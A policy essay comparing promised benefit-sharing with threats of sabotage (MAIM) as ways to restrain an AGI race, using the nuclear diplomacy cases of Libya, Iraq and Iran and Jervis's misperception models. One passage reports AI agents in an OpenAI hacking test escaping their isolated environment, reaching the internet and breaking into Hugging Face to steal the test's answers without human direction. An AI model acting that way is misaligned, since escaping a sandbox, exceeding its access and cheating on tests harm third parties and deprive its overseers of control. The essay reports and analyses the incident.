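In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Qaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In return, Libya could expect an end to sanctions and normal relations with the West. Libya shipped its nuclear equipment out of the country within months. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

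Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, and later Saddam's capture, made Qaddafi more afraid that his enemies would disarm him and then attack. This complicates the explanation that the invasion frightened him into the deal. Qaddafi asked for assurances. American and British officials kept potential spoilers out of the talks. They also showed the Libyans intelligence from inside the smuggling network that had supplied their programme, run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so that Qaddafi knew a confession would reveal little they hadn't already learned.

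Eight years after the deal, American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. The two countries intervened in response to his violent repression of an uprising, and Libya had not restarted its nuclear programme. Pauly nevertheless counts the intervention as a breach of the assurance. The United States and Britain had new leaders by then, so this is close to what Patell and Guest call a type shift. Qaddafi had benefited from the deal, but the benefits could not protect him from the countries that provided them.

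When John Bolton, the American national security adviser, spoke of a "Libya model" in 2018, North Korean state media replied that the United States had persuaded Libya to disarm and then "swallowed it up by force". A broken promise to one state can therefore make later bargains with others harder to reach. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that a coercer's reputation for restraint affects whether others believe its assurances. But a damaged reputation doesn't always prevent a deal, since Iran made its own nuclear deal with the United States and other powers less than four years after Qaddafi's death.

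### When states attack instead

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. A summary of a related dataset on Good Authority shows that some of these attacks took place during wars, including Allied raids on German facilities in the Second World War, strikes on Iran during its war with Iraq, and attacks on Iraq in 1991.

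In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps analysed every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter attackers. States were more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, a country they had already fought, one with a highly autocratic government, or one whose foreign policy interests were very different from their own.

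This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a frightened state may act despite the risks. It is weaker evidence that China would attack an American AI project, because a state without nuclear weapons can't retaliate on the scale the United States could. American leaders considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but they held back even though China was much weaker than it is now.

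Governments have also targeted nuclear scientists. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* describes a dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. The practice began with the Allied and Soviet race to capture German scientists during the Second World War. There is therefore ample precedent for Mueller's view that AI researchers would be among the likely targets of a preventive attack.

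The best-known peacetime strike came in June 1981, when Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is disputed. The reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and foreign suppliers would probably have cut off its fuel if Iraq had produced plutonium illegally.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from new Iraqi sources that the attack led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme, but also forced Iraqi scientists onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the nuclear site. The 1991 war then interrupted work that might otherwise have given Iraq the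 bomb Israel had tried to prevent.

No one can know whether Saddam would eventually have begun a secret programme without the raid. And an AI project that crossed MAIM's red line would already be trying to win, so an attack could not create that ambition. But it could make the state spend more and move its work to places that are harder for rivals to watch.

### Iran before the strikes

Iran is the most useful comparison because governments have used both instruments on its nuclear programme. According to Pauly, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the American invasion of Iraq made the threat of attack much more believable, even though nobody had offered it any assurance. This is some of the best evidence that a severe threat can work alone, but the concession was partial, and Iran moved some work underground and into activities it could more easily deny.

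In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet malware changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted responsibility. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to Iran's enrichment program range from a few months to about two years, and by 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

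Stuxnet caused serious damage without starting a war, which supports Hendrycks's preference for cyberattacks over missiles. It was less suited to changing Iran's mind, because a state that mistakes sabotage for faulty equipment doesn't know it is being warned. Once security researchers found the software in 2010, Iran also knew what to look for.

The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more. Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,000 and accepted limits on enrichment, many of them lasting 10 to 15 years. Inspectors gained daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted nuclear-related sanctions.

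Pauly attributes the nuclear agreement with Iran partly to better assurances. The Obama administration negotiated over the nuclear programme separately from Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and agreed with Congress on limits to congressional oversight of sanctions relief. Iran entered the negotiations only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if believable threats produce concessions.

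The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from it and restored American sanctions. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region. Leaving those two issues out had made a deal possible, but it also gave critics reasons to abandon the deal.

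European governments stayed in the deal, but many European companies left Iran because they feared American penalties. After waiting a year, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

A change of government was enough for the United States to abandon the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, though it had gained no sudden advantage over Iran since the deal was made in 2015. The deal's automatic penalty, the return of UN sanctions, applied only to Iranian cheating, and the United States faced nothing comparable for leaving. European governments triggered the penalty in 2025. AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that they did so because Iran had not begun direct talks with the United States, fully cooperated with inspectors or accounted for its highly enriched uranium. Iran responded by halting a new agreement on inspections. A treaty to share the benefits of AI would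 need penalties that could hurt the leading state as well.

### What bombing achieved

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June by attacking enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear site at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one that Iran had only just declared. Inspectors had planned to visit that plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material.

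The Trump administration said the strikes had set Iran back by years, but American intelligence analysts were less optimistic. The New Republic's *Trump's Iran War Is a Bigger Bust Than We Knew* reports their estimates, which Reuters obtained from unnamed sources. The table compares these with American estimates from the period of the 2015 deal. The two sets are only roughly comparable, because the earlier figures give the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, while the later ones give the time to build the bomb.

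| Period | Estimated time needed | Enriched uranium | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the deal | 2–3 months | Enough for 8–10 bombs after further enrichment | Regular access to declared plants |
| Under the deal, 2016–18 | About a year | Less than one bomb's worth | Daily access to enrichment plants |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | Enough for up to 10 bombs after further enrichment | Less access than under the deal |
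| After the strikes | 9–12 months | Possibly as much as before | No access to bombed sites |

The bombing therefore appears to have added about six months to the time Iran would need. It also destroyed equipment that the 2015 deal had left in place. But the deal removed most of Iran's uranium, while the bombing may have left nearly all of its most highly enriched uranium intact. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that inspectors had seen regular traffic outside the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but could not check what was inside.

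The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, a day after that report and two days after a round of talks in Geneva ended without a deal. Trump's aims included destroying Iran's missile capabilities and ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). Most of the attacks hit conventional military targets. By May the war had cost the United States at least $25 billion, and the estimate of 9 to 12 months had not changed. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs.

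The two governments then returned to promises. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a memorandum drafted in June under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. A waiver is easy to revoke, so Iran would have had to trust a government that had already abandoned one deal. Fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement, according to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

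More bombing does not seem to have made Iran easier to bargain with. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) relayed an American assessment that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. By late November the talks had stalled. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reports that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Araghchi asked what the point of an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. Arab News' *Trump says he wants 'real deal' with Iran* adds that Iran refused to send the uranium abroad and wanted guarantees that Washington was serious.

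The attacks on Iran show the assurance dilemma in practice. Each one makes the threat of another more believable, but also makes Iran doubt that compliance would bring peace. No one has shown that Iran has built a bomb, so supporters of the attacks can fairly say that they have not failed. Supporters of the 2015 deal can say the same of the period when it was in full operation, from January 2016 to May 2018. Without a war, the deal lengthened the estimated time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb, greatly reduced its uranium stockpile and produced far better information about its programme. The comparison favours the deal while both sides kept it, but is weaker evidence of what would have happened once the limits expired.

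### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

Nuclear suppliers can often share the benefits of the technology without sharing the means to build a weapon. Most power stations use uranium containing less than 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and inspectors can measure that percentage. Enrichment plants are an exception because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, which is why Iran's plants have caused so much trouble. Advanced AI is more like an enrichment plant than reactor fuel, because a general system that can design medicines may also help design weapons or better AI. Narrow models would be safer to share, but they might not satisfy a state that wants to develop its own AI.

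AI is also easier to copy. Iran could ship its uranium abroad, and the inspectors could weigh what remained. If a state deleted a dangerous model, other states would have to trust that it had kept no copy of the weights. An attacker couldn't be sure of eliminating the model either, since a copy on a few disks could survive strikes that destroyed every data centre. But the state would still need many chips to run the model at scale. This is a reason for both promises of benefit shares and threats of sabotage to focus on large computing facilities, which are harder to hide than model weights and take longer to replace.

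Governments controlled the weapons programmes in the main nuclear cases, but private companies develop most frontier AI and own much of the computing power it needs. A government that promised a rival a share of AI profits would have to tax its companies, buy a stake in them or persuade them to pay. The 2015 Iran deal shows how much a government's promise can depend on companies. European leaders wanted trade with Iran to continue but could not make their companies take the risk. Private ownership complicates attacks too, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve hospitals and businesses in several countries, including the attacker's own.

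The balance of power would also be different in an AGI race. Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran were much weaker than the United States, and those that were attacked had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The most important targets in the race would be the United States and China. If either bombed the other's AI industry for months, it could expect stronger retaliation than Iran can manage. Neither would be likely to give up a major AI programme in exchange for oil, reactors or sanctions relief. Any offer would have to be much larger, or include protection against the other's military use of AI.

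But promises might be more believable between states that are closer in power. Pauly suggests that very powerful states have more trouble convincing others that they will show restraint, and that this may be worse when one state dominates the world. China can punish the United States for breaking a promise in ways that Libya never could, so an American promise to China may be more believable today than the promise to Qaddafi was. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, China would be in something like Libya's position, with assurances from a country it could no longer hurt.

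## Which approach survives misperception better

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely to remove weapons programmes that Iraq had ended years earlier. States racing for AGI would have to judge each other's AI programmes, which are even harder to observe, so it matters what happens under promised benefit shares and under threats of sabotage when a government is wrong.

### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

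In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis describes two opposite ways in which misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility. One makes threats to protect itself, and the other takes them as proof of aggression and prepares to fight, which seems to justify more threats. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, takes their offers of compromise as weakness, and demands more. Jervis associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second.

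The same two mistakes could occur in a race for AGI. If China mainly fears American domination, an American threat to sabotage its data centres confirms that fear and gives it a reason to hide its work and speed up. If China mainly wants to dominate others, an offer of shared benefits may suggest that Washington is afraid to compete, and China might accept the benefits and keep racing.

Jervis argues that people who favour threats and people who favour conciliation disagree less about how states behave than about what a particular rival wants. This is very hard to find out, and historians who have had the archives from 1914 for decades still argue about whether Britain judged Germany correctly. A government therefore has to choose between a promise and a threat without being able to check what its rival wants.

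MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes on Jervis's models, warns against conceding resources that help the recipient take more later. Chips and model weights fit that description better than medicines do. Conceding to a strong state is also riskier than conceding to a weak one, because a strong state is more likely to conclude that its threats produced the concession. Threats work best against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Some aggressors believe they are defending themselves, and threatening them may be as dangerous as threatening a peaceful state.

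Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume their own peaceful aims are obvious. In 1950, as American troops advanced towards China's border with Korea, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would not intervene because it understood the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. This tendency gives some reason to prefer promises to threats, but not every growing conflict comes from a misunderstanding. Jervis thinks the United States and Japan became steadily more hostile before 1941 because their aims in China were incompatible.

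Governments can't remove this uncertainty, so Jervis advises them to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. The table applies that test to five mistakes.

| What a state gets wrong | Effect under a sharing agreement | Effect under a threat of sabotage | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's progress | It offers too much or too little | It attacks a harmless project or misses a dangerous one | It can renegotiate a share, but can't take back an attack |
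| A rival's intentions | It pays a state that keeps racing | It frightens a state that would have held back | It can stop paying, but fear may last for years |
| Where the red line is | The two sides argue over a payment | A state crosses the line unknowingly and suffers an attack | It can pay what it owes, but repairs take longer |
| Who caused a failure | An outage looks like a broken promise | An accident looks like sabotage | It can restore a service, but can't take back retaliation |
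| Whether a promise is being kept | A late payment looks like default, or a secret project goes unnoticed | A state that complied expects an attack anyway | A late payment is easy to fix, but a secret project may not be |

### How far ahead the rival is

A threat of sabotage depends heavily on knowing a rival's progress. In his critique of MAIM for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge it. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would do nothing until China had won.

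Arnold thinks governments will focus too much on computing power, chips and data centres because those are easiest to observe. Better algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, a model built with much less infrastructure than American frontier models. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and the work they would have to watch is spread over many labs. States that fear sabotage also have a reason to publish false information that makes them look further behind than they are.

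In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion, so Washington had physical evidence. Some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may take time to recognise it even after someone has built it.

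Under a sharing agreement, misjudging progress mostly means offering the wrong share. If the leader thinks its rival is further behind than it is, the offer will be too small and the rival will keep racing. The leader can raise the offer when it learns more, as long as the rival hasn't already won. Under a threat of sabotage, overestimating a rival's progress can start a war. Arnold worries that each side's fear would increase the other's, since a state that expects its rival to overestimate how far it has got has a reason to attack first.

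Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to build superintelligence, not MAIM, which is meant to make mistaken attacks less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a world that has no race, but it is less convincing as an argument for choosing threats over promises. A government that has prepared an attack and decided in advance what would justify it can act on a mistaken report more quickly than one that has prepared only to stop a payment.

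### How often an alarm would be wrong

Even very good intelligence would produce many false alarms if few projects were dangerous. Suppose a government reviews its rivals' AI projects, and 5 percent of them have crossed the red line. Its analysts detect 90 percent of these and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. In 1,000 reviews, they flag 45 of the 50 projects that have crossed the line and 95 of the 950 that haven't. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, are real.

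A rival that always complies faces the same 10 percent chance of a false alarm at every review. If the errors are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in eight reviews is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent.

If the government responds to a false alarm by suspending a payment, it can pay the money later with interest and apologise. It can't do much to make up for a strike that destroyed data centres and killed people. But a suspended payment won't stop a project that really has crossed the line.

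The next table compares the responses using the invented figures from the earlier example, in which missiles did more than a cyberattack to prevent domination but were much more likely to start a war. It assumes that a project over the line leads to domination unless someone stops it, and that suspending payments has no downside and no effect on the project.

| Response | Expected loss after one alarm | Expected loss after two independent alarms |
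|---|---|---|
| Suspend payments | 32 | 81 |
| Cyberattack | 26 | 59 |
| Missile strikes | 45 | 54 |

After one alarm, firing missiles is clearly a mistake, but a cyberattack looks slightly better than suspending payments, even though the target is innocent about two times out of three. The most likely result of poor information may therefore be repeated small attacks on states that have followed the rules.

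Those attacks would also make the threat less effective. A state that stays over the line for eight reviews is almost certain to set off an alarm, but a state that complies still has a 57 percent chance of setting one off. If every alarm leads to an attack, crossing the line raises the risk of attack by only 43 percentage points.

The government could wait for a second alarm before acting. If the two checks make unrelated errors, a project that fails both has an 81 percent chance of being over the line, and a compliant rival's risk of a false accusation over eight reviews falls to about 8 percent. However, the second check takes time, and requiring both alarms reduces the share of real violations caught from 90 percent to 81 percent. The checks also have to be independent, because two agencies that counted the same chip shipments would both mistake Arnold's cloud computing service for a race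 to superintelligence.

### What the rival wants

If the leader mistakes an ambitious rival for a frightened one, it may pay a state that is still racing. If it pays in stages, it loses only what it has already handed over and whatever the rival gained in the meantime. But the promise can also lead to war if the payments convince the rival that the leader will never fight. The MIT notes point out that a state that has received concessions may dismiss a later warning as a bluff and go too far.

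If the leader makes the opposite mistake and threatens a frightened rival, the leader may never discover the error. The rival will probably protect its data centres and become more secretive, which the leader may take as a sign of belligerence and therefore as proof that the threat was necessary. A sharing agreement is more likely to expose a mistake about intentions, because a state that has accepted payment and inspections has to make a deliberate effort to keep racing.

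### Finding the line by crossing it

Jervis wrote in an earlier article, *Deterrence and Perception*, that deterrence can fail when the two sides disagree about how much a punishment would hurt or how likely it is. They may also disagree about what would provoke it. A dispute over whether a training run broke the rules of a sharing agreement might delay a payment while lawyers and engineers argued, but a state threatened with sabotage might not learn what would provoke it until its computers stopped working.

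If talks failed, Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on early, limited sabotage to show a state that it had gone too far. A 1953 American intelligence estimate, quoted by Jervis, suggests why the state might not back down. Analysts considering how to pressure China and the Soviet Union into an armistice in Korea thought both would probably agree if they faced a clear choice between conceding and suffering much wider American attacks. But they expected that it would be extremely difficult to make the choice clear before the attacks began, and that once they had begun, communist prestige would be at stake, making concessions harder.

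A government whose AI project had just been sabotaged would have the same problem. Secret sabotage would spare it some public humiliation, but the government might not recognise the sabotage as a warning.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Wildeford and Delaney think uncertainty about who is responsible is a serious weakness of MAIM. They expect advanced AI to be able to imitate another country's coding style and methods, whereas a country under nuclear attack can usually tell where the missiles came from. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it, but this applies mainly to a state that has not yet started a project.

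If a state's AGI project suffers a setback, rivals that have threatened to sabotage it will be the obvious suspects, even if the cause was an accident. The state could also blame the wrong rival. Russia, for example, might damage an American project and let the United States blame China. Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) includes misjudgments about third states among the errors that can lead to war.

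In July 2026, AI agents carried out a serious cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No government had ordered the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack within hours. It could tell that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used.

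Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) says it had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, apart from a system for installing software. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that system and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) states that no human directed the attack.

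Even OpenAI may not have known at first what its agents were doing. It says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, but Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged in a technical report that it had missed several earlier signs of agents breaking out of their test environments.

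A state might mistake a similar attack for sabotage, though this is an inference from the incident, not something that happened. If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI lab and damaged a training run, Chinese investigators might have correctly traced the attack to an American company's computers but wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered it. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* notes that people who hear about a cyberattack tend to think of nation states and hacker groups. If Washington had already threatened to sabotage Chinese AI projects, its involvement would have seemed even more likely. An American denial might not have helped, because the government would have denied a secret attack too, and it might not have known the truth itself for the first few days.

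Chinese investigators couldn't rule out a state just because AI had done most of the hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* describes a campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude against more than 30 organisations, and AI agents did up to 90 percent of the work. In that case, as in the Hugging Face incident, the public learned who was responsible from the company that had made the AI. A Chinese lab might have to rely on an American company's word about who was responsible. A government that had ordered an attack could also claim that a test had gone wrong.

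A sharing agreement would not prevent accidents like this, and a suspicious government might still blame its partner. But the agreement would not include a standing threat to do what the accident did, and it would give the two sides' engineers a reason to be in contact before an accident happened. The agreement could also cause smaller misunderstandings. For instance, if a shared model went offline, the recipient might think the leader had cut it off. The leader could settle that by restoring the service.

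### When a broken promise goes unnoticed

Sharing agreements survive false accusations better than misplaced trust. A trailing state might accept payments while hiding a project, or the leader might secretly pass an agreed limit. If the other side finds out too late, stopping payments or restarting its own research will do little good.

Suppose a hidden project needs two years to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Inspectors look for it every six months, with a 30 percent chance of finding it each time. They have a 51 percent chance of finding it in the first year, when the honest state still has time to catch up. They have a 25 percent chance of finding it in the second year, when it is too late, and a 24 percent chance of never finding it. The honest state therefore loses 49 percent of the time.

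A state that relied on sabotage could act on a discovery in either year. If its attacks worked 80 percent of the time, it would lose only 39 percent of the time. The best argument for threats over promises is probably that threats leave a remedy available for longer. But this argument assumes that a state threatening sabotage would learn as much as one with an inspection agreement. If the state had to rely on spies with only a 15 percent chance of finding the project every six months, it would lose 62 percent of the time.

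A threat works only if the target believes that complying will spare it. An attack on a compliant project breaks that assurance, and the target may see no point in complying again. The leader can correct a missed payment before the other side gives up on the agreement, especially if the two sides have agreed on a grace period. It is much harder to persuade a state that an attack on its data centre was a mistake and won't happen again.

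### Seeing enough without exposing too much

Better verification would reduce most of these errors, but states have good reasons to resist it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that they help an attacker. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. States may then keep arming even though they would all prefer a limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had reason to worry, since American officials later admitted that spies had worked on the United Nations inspection teams.

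AI inspections could easily have the same problem. To check whether a data centre was running an intelligence recursion, inspectors might need to see its models, code and research records. To look for hidden projects, they would want to know where chips and electricity were going. A rival could use the same information to copy the research or work out which power transformer to destroy.

This is especially awkward for MAIM because the government asking for access is openly preparing to attack the sites it wants to inspect. Under a sharing agreement, the inspected state at least gets something in return, but what the inspectors learn will still help an attacker if the agreement collapses. Checking the payments themselves is much easier because an audit of a company's AI profits reveals commercial secrets but not how to disable a data centre.

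Self-verifying chips and confidential AI inspectors would reduce the conflict between openness and security. Arnold objects that a deterrence regime shouldn't depend on AI inspectors that don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. The same objection applies to sharing agreements that need such inspectors to find secret research, although these agreements could begin with payments for limits that are easier to check, such as a cap on the number of chips in known data centres.

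Espionage can also reassure a rival. Jervis recalls a historian's remark that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have relaxed if he could have read the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. If the czar had handed them over himself, the British would have suspected that he had written them to deceive. Jervis suggests that Soviet spies with access to American thinking may have done some good by giving Moscow convincing evidence that Washington's motives were defensive. A government that wants its rival to know it isn't seeking superintelligence may therefore benefit from leaving some of the rival's spies in place.

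## Whether promises and threats strengthen or weaken each other

A government that can't tell whether its rival is frightened or ambitious could both promise it a share of the benefits in return for restraint and threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. The combination might work where either would fail alone, but the promise and the threat could also make each other less believable.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

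In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, made the point about assurance that Pauly applies to nuclear diplomacy. An intruder has no reason to obey an armed guard unless he believes that stopping will save him. The assurance may be only that those who comply will escape punishment, or it may also include a reward.

Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to leave a project alone if it stays short of the red line. A trailing state may need more assurance than that. If it halts its project, it might avoid sabotage today but be at the leader's mercy in five years. A believable promise to share the benefits, particularly benefits that would help the state defend itself, would make halting less frightening. MIRI, which doubts that MAIM in its present form would deter states, sees promise in research on combining threats with inducements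 and "credible assurances for benefits sharing".

### Two weak measures that work together

The trailing state in the earlier examples valued holding back at 10 and racing at 35. Suppose the leader promises a share that would make holding back worth 50, but the state thinks the leader has only a 40 percent chance of paying (q = 0.4). Holding back is then worth 10 + 40 × 0.4 = 26, which is less than 35, so the promise fails and the state still prefers to race.

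Now suppose the leader threatens sabotage but offers nothing. The sabotage has a 30 percent chance of success (s = 0.3), and if it succeeds, the state ends up 15 worse off than if it had held back without an offer (c = 15). Racing is worth 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × (10 − 15) = 23, while holding back is worth only 10, so the threat fails too. If the leader combines the offer with the threat, holding back is worth 26 and racing is worth 23, so the state holds back.

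| What the leader does | Holding back | Racing | The state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 35 | Race |
| Promise only | 26 | 35 | Race |
| Threat only | 10 | 23 | Race |
| Both | 26 | 23 | Hold back |
| Both, but the threat lowers q to 0.3 | 22 | 23 | Race |
| Both, but the state protects its project and lowers s to 0.2 | 26 | 27 | Race |

With these numbers, the state holds back if q and s add up to at least 0.625. At s = 0.3, the combination fails if the threat lowers q below 0.325. A threat that lowered q by more than 0.3 would leave the leader further from its goal than the promise alone would.

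Adding a threat also reduces how much must be promised. Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, while a threat does so when it fails. At q = 0.4, a promise alone would have to be worth 72.5 to match racing, but 42.5 is enough with the threat in place.

The result depends on a state losing its share if it races and rivals sabotage its project. If the state could still return to the deal afterwards, racing would be worth 27.8 and the state would race. The result also depends on what Schelling called assurance, the state's confidence that rivals won't attack it if it complies. Suppose the state sees a 10 percent chance that they will attack anyway, in which case it would lose the share and end up with −5. Holding back is then worth 22.9, slightly less than racing, even if sabotage would still end the state's share.

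By combining a promise with a threat, the leader could also stop the race but provoke a war. In an earlier example, attacking the leader was worth 25. If the threat lowers q to 0.35, holding back is worth 24, which is better than racing but worse than attacking.

Tan finds a similar advantage in combining a share with a penalty, which in that model is a deposit that a state posts in advance and loses if it deploys unsafe AGI. In the earlier example, an expected penalty of 10 and a quarter share for the loser each doubled the value at which states rush to deploy. Together they quadruple it, from 20 to 80. A penalty alone leaves everything to the winner, so a state might accept losing its deposit in exchange for dominance. Without any sharing, the deposit would have to be twice the loss a catastrophe would cause either state to prevent premature deployment, and Tan accepts that no state could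 post that much if the catastrophe were global ruin. However, losing a deposit doesn't start a war, so the model supports combining shares with penalties in general more than it supports MAIM.

### Sabotage as a guarantee of payment

In the cases discussed so far, the leader makes both the promise and the threat. Under MAIM, the trailing state can also threaten sabotage, which could give the leader a selfish reason to pay the promised share.

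Suppose the leader owes 20, and losing its main AI project would cost it 60. It does better to pay if it thinks the chance that defaulting would lead to successful sabotage is above one in three. If it owes only 5 at a time, the chance need only be above one in twelve. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest something close to this, that states could back an agreement by threatening to disable any AI advances that violate it. They have limits on AI development in mind, but a treaty could also treat a missed payment as a violation.

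To enforce promised payments by threatening an attack, the trailing state would have to be willing to risk war over money, which is hard to believe if the leader has missed one small payment. An agreed way to switch off some of the leader's computers would be a more believable penalty. Barnett and Scher ask what the "palatable and viable version" of putting bombs under each other's data centres would be, and a shared off-switch is one candidate.

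The guarantee may also weaken with time. Barnett and Scher worry that victims will learn from each act of sabotage how to prevent the next, until no methods are left. Suppose half of the promised gain is due while sabotage still works, and the guarantee raises the chance of receiving that half from 40 to 80 percent, while the chance of receiving the rest stays at 40 percent. Holding back is then worth 10 + 20 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 = 34, almost as much as racing was worth before anyone threatened the trailing state's own project.

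If the threat of sabotage kept the leader from ever gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the leader could never safely default on its promise to share benefits. This is the best reason to combine the two approaches. But the threat would have to work for as long as the payments continued, and MAIM's proponents expect it to work for only some years.

### From a standoff to a shared project

Hendrycks and colleagues end their paper with a hopeful scenario in which countries that avoid the most dangerous moves grow richer from ordinary uses of AI, their leaders see more to gain from trade, and relations improve. Only then would states begin the slow, supervised recursion with "negotiated benefit-sharing" that is meant to end the standoff.

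Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the risk they accept of losing control of AI near three in a million, the chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first atomic test. They fear that a race would push states to accept a risk above 10 percent.

The account doesn't specify how large the shares would be or what would stop a state from withholding them. The paper does warn of a similar problem within countries, where citizens can't rely on a share of AI wealth that their government may later withhold. It suggests giving each citizen a key to some computing power that only that person can activate or rent out. States could try something similar with one another, but a key is useful only while the computers it unlocks are beyond the leading state's control.

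Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because the monitoring that supports threats of sabotage could later support an agreement. They add that states reluctant to cooperate might give in to pressure.

The point about monitoring is convincing, since an inspector who can tell whether a project has crossed a red line can also tell whether a state has earned its share of the benefits. The point about pressure is weaker. MIRI notes that states have reason to resist this kind of blackmail, and that rivals would have to scrutinize openness gained through coercion before trusting it.

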